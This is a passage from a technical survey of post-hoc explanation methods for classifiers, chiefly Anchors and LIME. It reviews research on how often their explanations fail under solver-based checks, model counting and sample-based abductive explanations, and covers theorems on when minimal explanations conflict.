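Errors in the precision estimate can let through rules whose true precision is below the threshold. In the paper's algorithm, the lower confidence bound on a rule's precision has to exceed the threshold. Seldon's implementation, Alibi, requires only that the estimate reach the threshold and that the lower bound exceed the threshold minus 0.05. Its default settings for tabular data use a threshold of 0.95 and a confidence parameter of 0.1. If 190 out of 200 samples keep the class, the estimate is 0.95 and the lower bound is about 0.91, which is above the required 0.90, so the rule passes. The code also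 repeats the test for rules of different lengths and after each new batch of samples, which gives an imprecise rule several chances to pass by luck. Larger samples reduce this problem.

Drawing more samples cannot reveal counterexamples that the sampler never produces. In the chess dataset from earlier, a rule with three literals fits about 8.6 billion instances. Anchors takes the other 33 values together from one of the 3,196 rows, so it can produce only about one in 2.7 million of these instances. If the classifier predicts the same class for all the instances that Anchors can produce, the rule has a precision of exactly 1, but there may still be counterexamples among the rest.

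Many of the missing instances may be impossible chess positions. Marques-Silva acknowledges a similar objection to testing anchors on the whole feature space, and cites later work with less negative results when the test accounts for which inputs are plausible. But a dataset of this size can also lack possible positions, so a sampler that reuses whole rows will leave out some realistic counterexamples too.

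Held-out data can reveal errors of the first two kinds for ordinary inputs. In the nine combinations that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, the average precision of anchors on unseen rows was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and it fell below 95% in two of them. LIME's average precision was between 65.7% and 81.0% when a simulated user applied each explanation to every row, however far the row was from the input being explained. So anchors are roughly as precise as intended on data like the data they came from. But these are averages over many rules, and an individual rule may be much less precise.

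### Better ranges and different samples

Like LIME, Anchors divides numeric features into ranges, so its rules can't separate applicants on either side of a cut-off that lies inside a range. Ribeiro and colleagues guarantee that the search can always fall back on a rule that exactly matches the instance, but this fails if even the full list of ranges contains too many instances of another class. According to Alibi's guide, the precision threshold may then be unreachable, and the program returns a rule with precision below it.

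*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) compares five ways of choosing the ranges. Three were already available in Anchors and divide the data into quarters, into tenths, or at points that separate the classifier's classes well. Delaunay adds clustering and a method called MDLP, which also uses cut points that separate the classes but is designed to use as few as possible. The tests cover three synthetic and two real datasets, with four types of classifier.

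Delaunay scores rules by F1, which combines precision with coverage as a share of the maximum possible. MDLP had the best average rank. On the Titanic data, it scored 0.93 against 0.42 for quarters, and its rules averaged 2.6 conditions instead of 3.5. On the income data, however, quarters scored 0.98 with all four classifiers, while MDLP scored about 0.96 with two and 0.66 with the others. The Titanic scores are identical for all four classifiers, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

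Most of the improvement on the Titanic data is probably in coverage. If the rules had a precision of about 0.95 under both methods, the F1 scores imply that coverage rose from about 27% of its maximum to about 90%. Broader rules are more useful, but the precision threshold still allows the same share of exceptions.

Anchors normally perturbs a text by masking some words or replacing them with others of the same grammatical type. In some experiments, no rule reached a precision of 0.95. Delaunay's method instead keeps the original words and adds others that often occur near them, so a rule can include the absence of a word, such as "does not contain *caring*".

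On tweets, the new method's F1 was 0.82 to 0.95, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for replacing words and 0.27 to 0.44 for masking them. On film reviews, masking did best, with scores of at least 0.98. These averages come from only ten texts. Delaunay defines precision and coverage relative to the perturbed texts, which differ between the methods, so the scores may not be directly comparable. The new method never removes an original word, so a high score on its samples is no evidence about texts missing one of those words.

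## Checking LIME and Anchors explanations against the whole model

LIME and Anchors use only a classifier's outputs. Researchers with access to the model itself can test an explanation against the whole feature space by expressing the check as a logic problem. The test treats each explanation as a sufficient reason for the prediction, although neither method formally guarantees that.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

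The first step is to write the classifier as a formula $\mathcal{M}$ that links every instance to its class. To test an explanation $E$ of an instance with class $c$, the researcher then asks a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to solve

$$E \;\wedge\; \mathcal{M} \;\wedge\; (\text{class} \neq c).$$

Any solution contains the literals of $E$ and gets a different class, so it is a counterexample. If the solver proves there is no solution, the explanation is correct. Once a few feature values settle the class, the solver can rule out every instance that shares them without trying each one. The search can still take very long in the worst case, but it is often quick for models of moderate size.

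*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied the test to boosted tree ensembles trained with XGBoost. Each class has its own trees. Every tree adds a number to the score of its class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The formula has one statement for each path through each tree, such as "if the animal has a tail, this tree contributes −0.0547", and one sum for each class. The last condition, that the class is not $c$, requires some other class to score at least as high as $c$.

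They illustrate this with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has a single tree, which asks a single question.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
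| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |

A pit viper is venomous and has a tail and a backbone, but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. Reptile is the only class with a positive score, so the model classifies it as a reptile. Anchors explained this decision by "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". A toad in the dataset fits all four literals. But it has no venom and no tail, so reptile scores −0.0445 and amphibian scores 0.0079. The model therefore classifies the toad as an amphibian, which makes it a counterexample to the Anchors explanation.

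The table also shows that the model never uses hair or teeth, so half of the explanation is irrelevant. The explanation omits venom and the tail, which distinguish the viper from the toad.

The solver could equally well have returned a pit viper with feathers, which the model would call a bird. The explanation doesn't exclude feathers, and the formula doesn't encode which animals exist.

### Failure rates on five datasets

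Ignatiev and colleagues then ran the test on five datasets. Two concern reoffending. "Recidivism" covers people released from prison in North Carolina, and "compas" covers defendants whom a commercial program had scored for risk. The other three are about income ("adult"), bad loans ("lending") and credit risk ("german"). For each dataset they trained one XGBoost model with 50 trees per class, each tree at most three questions deep, and explained every distinct instance with both LIME and Anchors.

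LIME requires the user to set how many features it lists. For each instance, Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the size of an abductive explanation they had already computed, but they gave Anchors no such number. LIME's list was therefore always long enough for a correct explanation, and could fail only by containing the wrong features.

| Dataset | Distinct instances | Incorrect: Anchors | Incorrect: LIME | Correct but redundant: Anchors | Correct but redundant: LIME | Correct and minimal: Anchors | Correct and minimal: LIME |
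|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0.2% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Over all 15,467 instances, about 64% of the Anchors explanations and 61% of the LIME explanations were incorrect. Anchors did worse on four of the five datasets, though LIME might not have done better if it had needed to determine the right explanation size.

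The length of the explanations accounts for much of the difference between the lending result and the others. On lending, Anchors listed 1.3 literals on average, and the minimal correct explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues derived from its output had 1.4. The model's prediction there usually depends on one or two features, and Anchors finds them. On the german data, Anchors listed 2.2 literals where the correct explanations had 9.0, and on recidivism 3.3 where they had 6.0, so most of these anchors are too short to guarantee the prediction.

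A LIME explanation can be redundant even at the "right" size because one decision may have several abductive explanations of different lengths. If LIME is set to list four features and two of them suffice on their own, the other two are redundant. This happened for about a fifth of the compas instances.

The test took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per explanation on four of the datasets, and 1.33 seconds on the german data.

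### Repairing an incorrect explanation

A solver can also correct a faulty explanation. The repair method of Ignatiev and colleagues starts from the complete instance, which is always sufficient, and removes literals in two passes:

1. It tries to drop each literal that the faulty explanation left out. After each attempt, the solver checks whether the remaining literals still guarantee the class. If they do, the literal stays out, and otherwise it goes back in.
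2. It does the same with the literals of the faulty explanation itself.

The result is an abductive explanation. The method tests the original literals last, after discarding whatever could have replaced them, which gives them the best chance of being kept. Finding the correct explanation closest to the original is a much harder problem, and the method doesn't always do it. If the original explanation is correct but redundant, the second pass alone is enough.

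The repaired explanation for the pit viper is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail". It keeps two of Anchors' four literals, drops hair and teeth, and adds four new ones. Surprisingly, it leaves out venom, but an animal that fits these six literals and has no venom still scores −0.0445 for reptile, narrowly above the next best score, −0.0537 for mammal. Venom could also have replaced the tail, since a venomous animal scores 0.0290 for reptile and no animal scores more than 0.0079 for amphibian.

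"Repair" understates some of these changes. On the german data, the average explanation grew from 2.2 literals to 9.0, so at least three-quarters of the final literals were not in the anchor.

### Newer checks on neural networks

Tree ensembles are relatively easy to write as formulas. Neural networks are harder, and researchers often restrict the test to a small region around the input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues did this for three image classifiers in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025). They fixed the pixels in each explanation, let every other pixel vary within a small range around its original value, and used a verification tool to check whether the class could change. On 100 images per dataset, the tool confirmed 25% of the Anchors explanations for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

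These low figures are striking because the test covers only nearby inputs. But neural networks can change their answer after tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image, which random sampling would almost never find. Verification tools also often use approximate bounds on a network's output, so some explanations that the tool did not confirm may still be sufficient.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of networks that predict the next step in a process such as a loan application. It gives random values to the features outside each explanation instead of using a solver. Of the explanations that Anchors produced within ten minutes, between 9% and 17% passed on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, 52% passed, but Anchors finished in time for only 4% of the predictions. A correct explanation would pass any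 such test, so the shares that are correct can't be higher than these. However, many of the random inputs must have been nonsense, because random values can put the events of a process in an impossible order.

*Extending XReason* (2025) reports an average overlap of 0.37 between LIME's feature rankings and a solver's explanations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is weaker evidence of error, because a LIME explanation can differ from the solver's explanation and still match another correct one.

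### Are the counterexamples possible inputs?

An obvious objection to these failure rates is that they include counterexamples that could never occur, such as a feathered viper. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much this matters. They extracted rules about the features from the training data, such as "if the person is a husband, then the person is married", and kept only rules with no exception in those data. If $\varphi$ stands for all the rules together, an explanation $E$ of an instance $x$ now counts as correct when

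$$\forall y \in \mathbb{F}:\quad E \subseteq y \,\wedge\, \varphi(y) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(y) = \kappa(x).$$

In practice, they add the rules to the solver's formula, so it can return only counterexamples that obey them.

They used 24 public datasets and divided the numeric features into ranges in several ways, which produced 62 datasets in total. They trained three classifiers on each: a decision list (a sequence of if-then statements), boosted trees, and a binarized neural network (whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1). They also tested SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The table gives the average percentage of correct explanations, first with all inputs allowed and then with only inputs that obey the rules.

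| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |

The objection is largely right about Anchors, because about two-thirds of its incorrect explanations had no counterexample that obeyed the rules. LIME's results also improved, but more than half of its explanations were still incorrect on two of the three kinds of model.

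SHAP's scores call for some caution because of how Yu and colleagues turned the weights of SHAP and LIME into explanations. They took every feature whose weight favoured the predicted class, which can produce a long list, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained more literals than necessary, often many more.

The larger uncertainty is in the rules, which may have exceptions even if the training data contains none. One of the paper's examples uses a table of six people and a decision list that predicts a high income for everyone who is married. Among the unmarried, it predicts a low income for men who are not listed as husbands. One man in the table is separated and not in a family, and the list predicts a low income for him. The correct explanation needs all three facts, that he is separated, male and not in a family.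 The six rows also support the rule "men who are not in a family are separated", and with that rule, "male and not in a family" is enough. But some married men live apart from their families. They are exceptions to the rule, and the decision list predicts a high income for them, so the shorter explanation is wrong.

On the real datasets, the average rule held for about 99% of new rows. But Yu and colleagues extracted almost 2,000 rules per dataset on average, so if each new row had a 1% chance of breaking each rule, it would break nearly 20 of them. The violations may be concentrated in a few datasets or a few odd rows, but the rules probably exclude a fair number of inputs that do occur. They also allow some impossible inputs, because not every impossibility follows from a short rule. The true percentages could therefore be higher or lower than the second figures in the table, though not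 lower than the first.

Impossible inputs can still be relevant. Iser (2024) argues in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* that if an exact explanation conflicts with background knowledge, so does the model. Suppose a classifier guarantees a high income only for people who are both "husband" and "married". The literal "married" is useless to an applicant, but an auditor can see from it that the model has not learned that all husbands are married. It also matters if someone enters data incorrectly and the model receives an unmarried husband.

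Marques-Silva thinks explanations of this kind are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy, even when background knowledge is taken into account. That seems too sweeping for Anchors, since a solver reports a rule as incorrect whether it has a single rare exception or fails half the time.

### How many exceptions an anchor has

Anchors tolerates exceptions, usually up to 5% of the perturbed instances that fit a rule, so Ribeiro and colleagues could reply that they had allowed for counterexamples. To test this defence, somebody has to count the exceptions. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did so for binarized neural networks. Such a network translates into a formula of true-or-false variables, and a program called a model counter can estimate how many solutions a formula has. (A "model" here is a solution, not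 a classifier.) They counted the instances that fit an anchor $A$ and those among them that keep the original class, and divided:

$$\frac{\#\{y \in \mathbb{F} : A \subseteq y,\ \kappa(y) = \kappa(x)\}}{\#\{y \in \mathbb{F} : A \subseteq y\}}.$$

Exact counting was too slow even for these small networks, with about 25 neurons per layer. The approximate counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with 80% confidence. But its typical error in earlier tests was about 4%, and Narodytska and colleagues report similar accuracy in their own trials.

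Narodytska and colleagues computed anchors for 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets, with a precision threshold of 0.95. The estimated precision of these anchors averaged more than 0.99. The second column below gives the average gap between the estimated precision and the precision computed by counting. For the third column, they counted only instances that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

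| Dataset | Average gap, all matching instances | Average gap, nearby instances only |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The 5% of exceptions that Anchors tolerates does not explain its failures if precision is measured over all possible inputs. The share of exceptions averaged roughly 0.14 on the lending dataset, 0.26 on recidivism and 0.35 on adult, when the tolerance allows at most 0.05. Even among nearby instances, the share was well above 0.05.

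The count gives every combination of values the same weight, but Anchors estimates precision using values drawn from real rows, in which some combinations are common and others never occur. In the university admissions example, the rule "work experience" has a precision of 0.96 if 95% of applicants have a good GPA, and 0.63 if half do. A model counter would always return 0.63, because it treats good and poor GPAs as equally frequent. Both figures are correct, yet they differ by about a third, much like the gap on the adult data.

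Narodytska and colleagues conclude that some of Anchors' estimates are "unrealistically high", and Iser repeats the point. The counts don't establish that for inputs like those in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for other models on unseen rows of the same three datasets and found them about as precise as intended. Both results can be true, because an anchor may be right about nearly every ordinary applicant and wrong about a third of all combinations of feature values. A more informative figure would be the share of exceptions among inputs that could actually occur. The counting formula could include rules like those of Yu and colleagues, who checked only whether an exception exists.

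Even if an anchor's stated precision is correct, it gives limited information about any one person. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the classifier may be a decision tree of any depth, anchors with a precision below 1 are "fully uninformative", whereas a precision of exactly 1, or a known limit on the tree's depth, makes them informative. This is because a deep enough tree can place its exceptions anywhere. If a rule has a precision of 0.99 and a new applicant fits it, some tree gives the rule that precision and puts this applicant in the remaining 1%, and the rule alone can't exclude that tree. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real classifiers are usually more regular, but trusting an anchor with a precision below 1 still requires assuming that the classifier is fairly simple.

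Because anchors tolerate exceptions, they can also contradict each other, which Ribeiro and colleagues had thought unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes a rerun of their experiments on the adult, lending and recidivism data with four kinds of model (boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks). The researchers generated anchors for the whole validation set and looked for pairs that apply to the same instance but predict different classes. They found such pairs in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, least often for random forests and most often for logistic regression. Some of the shared instances may describe people who could not exist, but at least one anchor in every such pair is incorrect over the full feature space.

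## Abductive explanations from a fixed sample, and why short ones conflict

Two anchors can contradict each other partly because Anchors allows exceptions to its rules and draws new inputs for every rule it tests. Sample-based abductive explanations avoid both causes because they must have no counterexample in one fixed sample. They don't need a precision threshold, estimates or access to the classifier's internals, but they can still contradict each other.

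### Finding a minimal explanation

To exclude an instance, an explanation needs at least one literal that the instance lacks. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, build on this idea. To explain one instance, the target:

1. Take every instance in the sample whose class differs from the target's.
2. For each one, list the features on which it differs from the target.
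3. Choose a set of features that includes at least one from every list, and that would miss some list if it lost any feature.
4. Give the chosen features the values they have in the target.

A set with at least one member from every list is a *hitting set*. If an explanation includes a feature from an instance's list, the instance has a different value for that feature and doesn't fit the explanation. If the explanation includes no feature from the list, the instance has all the explanation's literals and is a counterexample. The explanations that are valid on the sample are therefore exactly the hitting sets, and the sample-based abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets.

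*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses an example with nine instances and five binary features, A to E. The target is row 9.

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | Class | Differs from row 9 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D, E |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, E |
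| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, D |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B, D, E |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (same class) |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (same class) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (target) |

Only A hits the list for row 2, and only C hits the list for row 3, so every valid explanation contains both. A also hits the list for row 4, which leaves rows 1, 5 and 6. D hits all three. Without D, the explanation needs E for row 1 and B for row 5, and either of these also hits row 6. So there are exactly two sample-based abductive explanations, A=C=D=1 and A=B=C=E=1. The second is longer but also minimal, because dropping any of its literals would allow a counterexample.

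Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on these nine rows and ran Anchors on it. Anchors returned the rule A=B=E=1. Row 3 fits this rule, but its class is 0 in both the table and the forest's prediction. The rule leaves out C, the only feature that separates row 3 from the target.

This error is larger than the usual threshold of 0.95 should allow. If Anchors took the values of C and D from a random row of the table, one draw in nine would reproduce row 3, so the rule's true precision would be at most 0.89. The example is therefore probably due to an estimation error or an unusual setting, as well as to Anchors' tolerance for exceptions.

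### What the search costs

Let the sample have $m$ instances and $n$ features. Checking an explanation takes at most $n$ comparisons per instance, so the time grows at most in proportion to $mn$, written $O(mn)$. To find an explanation, Cooper and Amgoud start from the whole target and try to drop each literal in turn, checking the sample after each attempt. With $n$ attempts, this takes $O(mn^2)$ time.

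Marques-Silva and colleagues reduce this to $O(mn)$ with a method that Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues call FastAXp. It counts how many features from each difference list are still in the explanation. Dropping a feature lowers the count of every list that contains it. If any count reaches zero, the explanation no longer hits that list, so the method puts the feature back. Testing a feature now takes one pass over the counts instead of a complete new check. With 10,000 instances and 100 features, this takes roughly a million steps instead of a hundred million. No general method can do much better, because reading the sample already takes $O(mn)$ time.

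The result depends on the order in which FastAXp tries to drop features. In the nine-row example, alphabetical order gives A=C=D=1. If FastAXp starts with D, it can drop D but then has to keep B and E, which gives A=B=C=E=1. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues report this longer explanation for FastAXp.

Finding a *shortest* explanation is much harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every sample. Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. They turn any such problem into an explanation problem with one instance for each element and one feature for each set. An instance differs from the target on a feature exactly when its element belongs to that set, so the features in a shortest explanation correspond to the fewest sets that cover every element.

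Listing all the minimal explanations can also be infeasible. Suppose 60 features form 30 pairs, and the sample contains the target and 30 instances of another class, each differing from the target on both features of a different pair and on no others. Any choice of one feature from each pair is then a minimal explanation. There are $2^{30}$ such choices, so a sample of 31 instances can give over a billion minimal explanations of one decision.

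Typical datasets are easier than these worst cases. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested 30 datasets with up to 250 features and, in the largest, more than a million rows. The slowest search for a shortest explanation took 67 seconds, about the same as the slowest search for any minimal one. These times exclude a preparation step that discarded every list containing another list. (In the nine-row example, it would discard row 4's list, because anything that hits row 2 also hits row 4.) The step took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets, and almost nine hours on the slowest. FastAXp gives correct results without it.

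### Five methods compared

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues propose another method, CovAXp, designed to find explanations that are nearly as short as possible without the computation a guarantee would require. It scores each feature by the number of difference lists that contain it, plus the share of same-class instances that match the target on it. It then adds features in order of score, rejecting any that would make an earlier choice redundant, and backtracks if it can't continue.

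In the nine-row example, E has the highest score, 4, followed by D with 3.67. CovAXp chooses both. It then needs A to hit row 2, but adding A would make E redundant, since D already hits rows 1 and 6 and A would hit row 4. So CovAXp goes back to E alone, adds A, B and C, and misses the shorter explanation.

Two other methods also use the difference lists. GreedyCF adds small groups of features until it has at least one from every list, but it doesn't always remove features that become redundant. In the example, it starts from B and returns A=B=C=D=1, although B is unnecessary. OptConsistentRule searches for a shortest explanation and finds A=C=D=1.

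Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues compared the five methods on 35 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, used up to 10,000 training rows as the sample, and explained ten random instances. The table covers 322 of the 350 instances, because Anchors or GreedyCF ran out of time or memory on the others.

| Method | Average number of literals | Most literals | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) | Other-class instances excluded | Same-class instances covered |
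|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 54 | 62.0 | 600 (limit) | 96% | 26% |
| GreedyCF | 4.54 | 33 | 19.6 | 600 (limit) | 100% | 8% |
| OptConsistentRule | 2.36 | 6 | 1.36 | 216 | 100% | 10% |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 11 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 100% | 5% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 7 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 100% | 13% |

CovAXp's explanations are on average only 5% longer than the shortest possible ones. But OptConsistentRule usually finds a shortest explanation in a second or two, so CovAXp's main advantage is avoiding the occasional search that takes minutes.

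In the column for excluded instances, the last four methods score 100% by design, because Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues tested each rule on the same sample that the method had used to build it. Anchors instead builds its rules from perturbed inputs that it generates. Its rules had at least one counterexample in the sample in 256 of the 322 cases, but their average precision there was 0.97, about what Anchors is designed to achieve. They also covered twice as many instances of the target's class as CovAXp's rules. A fairer comparison would test all five methods on new instances.

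CovAXp can also allow exceptions. When it had to exclude only 96% of other-class instances, its rules were shorter than Anchors' on 30 of 34 datasets. On 28 of them, they were also shorter than the shortest rules without exceptions.

### What the sample can't guarantee

A perfect score on the sample does not guarantee a perfect score on the rest of the feature space. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four binary features. The classifier assigns class 1 if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1, or if $f_3$ and $f_4$ are both 1. The target is 1111, and the sample contains six of the 16 possible instances. Three of these, 0100, 0101 and 0110, have class 0.

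All three have $f_1 = 0$, so "$f_1 = 1$" is a minimal explanation on this sample. The only other one is "$f_3 = 1, f_4 = 1$", which is correct. The shorter explanation is false because three of the eight instances in the feature space with $f_1 = 1$ have class 0, and the sample contains none of those three. A method that looks for the shortest explanation would return the false one.

Sampling makes explanations look shorter than they should be. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove that every abductive explanation of a sampled instance contains a sample-based one, because a correct explanation has no counterexamples in any sample. Dropping the literals that the sample doesn't require therefore leaves a sample-based explanation. The shortest sample-based explanation is never longer than the shortest correct one, so the average of 2.36 literals in the table is only a lower limit on what the forests'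 decisions require.

The difference lists are more reliable. Row 3 of the earlier example shows that changing C from 1 to 0 would move the target to class 0, and this holds whatever the classifier does on other inputs. Such a list is a *contrastive explanation* of why the target didn't get another class. Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based contrastive explanations "pessimistic", because a larger sample may show that changing fewer features is enough. They call sample-based abductive explanations "optimistic", because a larger sample may show that they need more literals.

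If the sample is random, it does support a weaker, statistical guarantee. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, limit explanations to $k$ literals and accept some errors. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the target's class for instances that fit it and the other class for all the rest. A solver looks for the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its error rate over the whole distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for a rule of that length, provided that

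$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[k \ln n + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right].$$

With 60 features, five literals, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires about 19,300 instances. That number grows slowly as features are added, even though the feature space grows fast.

However, the error rate is an average over all instances, while a user cares about those that fit the explanation. If a rule fits only 4% of all instances and is wrong on 2% of all instances, up to half of those it fits could be counterexamples. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for the share of counterexamples holds only on average, not for every instance someone might want to explain.

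They tested the method on neural networks for 25 tabular datasets, limiting each explanation to at most five literals. On 20 datasets, an average of less than 20% of the random inputs that fit an explanation were counterexamples, but the average reached 66% on a tumour dataset. Anchors did worse on all 25, partly because its rules sometimes predicted a different class from the one the instance had received.

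### Why minimal explanations conflict

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui illustrate the conflict with a dataset of 101 zoo animals, each described by 16 features and assigned to one of seven classes, such as mammal or bird. They assume a classifier that gets all 101 right. "Gives milk" explains why the antelope is a mammal, since every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal. Likewise, "has feathers" explains why the crow is a bird. Each explanation has a single literal and is valid on the sample, but they conflict because they have no feature in common, so an animal with feathers that gives milk would have to be both a mammal and a bird.

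The conflict matters even though no such animal is in the data, because similar conflicts can involve real animals. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that separates mammals from other animals, with "gives milk" as the explanation for a mouse and "lays eggs" as the explanation for an eagle. A platypus does both, but if the sample happened to contain no platypus, both explanations would be valid on it. A real animal could also cause the zoo conflict, because pigeons have feathers and feed their chicks a secretion called crop milk, which someone might reasonably record as milk.

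The small tree model in Ignatiev and colleagues' study of animals would classify an animal with both feathers and milk as a mammal. For this model, "gives milk" is a correct explanation, but "has feathers" is not. "Has feathers and gives no milk" would be correct. In the zoo data, however, no feathered animal gives milk, so "gives no milk" looks unnecessary. A method that requires minimal explanations therefore removes this literal, which would have prevented the conflict.

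One might hope to avoid conflicts by choosing more carefully among the minimal explanations. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that this can't always work. They require four properties:

- Each explanation is part of the instance it explains.
- Each explanation is minimal on the sample.
- Every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation (success).
- Explanations of differently classified instances never fit the same instance (coherence).

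The proof first shows that a method with these properties can return only explanations valid on the sample. Suppose it returned an explanation $E$ of $x$ with a counterexample $y$ in the sample. By success, $y$ also has an explanation $E'$, which is part of $y$. Then $E$ and $E'$ both fit $y$ but explain instances with different classes, which violates coherence.

Now take a sample of three instances with two binary features, in which 01 has class 0, 10 has class 1 and 00 has class 2. There are four possible explanations of 01:

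| Possible explanation of 01 | Sampled instances that fit it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No literals | 01, 10, 00 | Not valid, because of 10 and 00 |
| $f_1 = 0$ | 01, 00 | Not valid, because of 00 |
| $f_2 = 1$ | 01 | Valid and minimal |
| $f_1 = 0, f_2 = 1$ | 01 | Valid, but $f_1 = 0$ is unnecessary |

The method must return "$f_2 = 1$" for 01. By the same reasoning with the features swapped, it must return "$f_1 = 1$" for 10. Both explanations fit the instance 11, which is not in the sample, but 01 and 10 have different classes. The method therefore violates coherence, so no method can have all four properties on every sample.

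The proof holds whatever the class of 11, but it requires the instance 00. Without 00, the method could explain 01 by "$f_1 = 0$" and 10 by "$f_1 = 1$", and no instance satisfies both.

The example uses three classes, but the problem also arises with two. Take three binary features and a sample in which 010 and 001 have class 0, while 000 and 101 have class 1. The instance 010 differs from 000 only on $f_2$, so every valid explanation of 010 must include "$f_2 = 1$". This condition is enough on its own because no other sampled instance satisfies it. Similarly, 101 differs from 001 only on $f_1$, and its only minimal explanation is "$f_1 = 1$". The two explanations conflict at 110 and 111, where both apply but give different classes.

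Each of these instances has only one minimal explanation, so a better way of choosing among explanations can't help. Cooper and Amgoud, for example, also define explanations that must fit as many sampled instances as possible. This requirement rules out some accidental explanations, but the remaining ones still violate coherence.

Some samples cause no conflicts, even under the theorem. If the sample is the whole feature space, minimal explanations are always coherent because they are all correct. In other samples, every explanation can conflict with another. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier give an example with four binary features, three classes and seven of the 16 possible instances. These seven instances have eight different minimal explanations, and each explanation conflicts with at least one other.

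At least four of the eight explanations must be false. Three of them, one for each class, fit the unsampled instance 1000. That instance can have only one class, so at least two of the three are false. Another three, again one for each class, fit 0110, so at least two of those are false too.

### Which properties can go together

Amgoud (2021) began this line of work in *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, to find out why LIME and Anchors sometimes give incorrect explanations. The paper distinguishes "absolute" explanations, which come from the whole feature space, from "plausible" ones, which come from part of it. Only absolute explanations are sure to be coherent, and a new instance can overturn a plausible one. In a talk the same year, Amgoud (2021) described a choice between retracing the model's internal process, which gives certain explanations but isn't feasible for every model,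 and comparing inputs with outputs, which works for any model but gives only plausible explanations.

In 2023, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier stated the conflict between success and coherence as a general theorem about minimal explanations. A year later, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui treated minimality as a property that a method may or may not have. They listed ten such properties, which they call axioms, and worked out which combinations are possible. Apart from validity on the sample and the four properties in the proof, the most important are completeness, which requires the method to return every explanation that is valid on the sample, and monotonicity, which requires an explanation to remain acceptable when the sample grows.

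Coherence is also incompatible with completeness. In the three-instance example, a method that returns every valid explanation returns both "$f_2 = 1$" and "$f_1 = 1$", and these explanations conflict.

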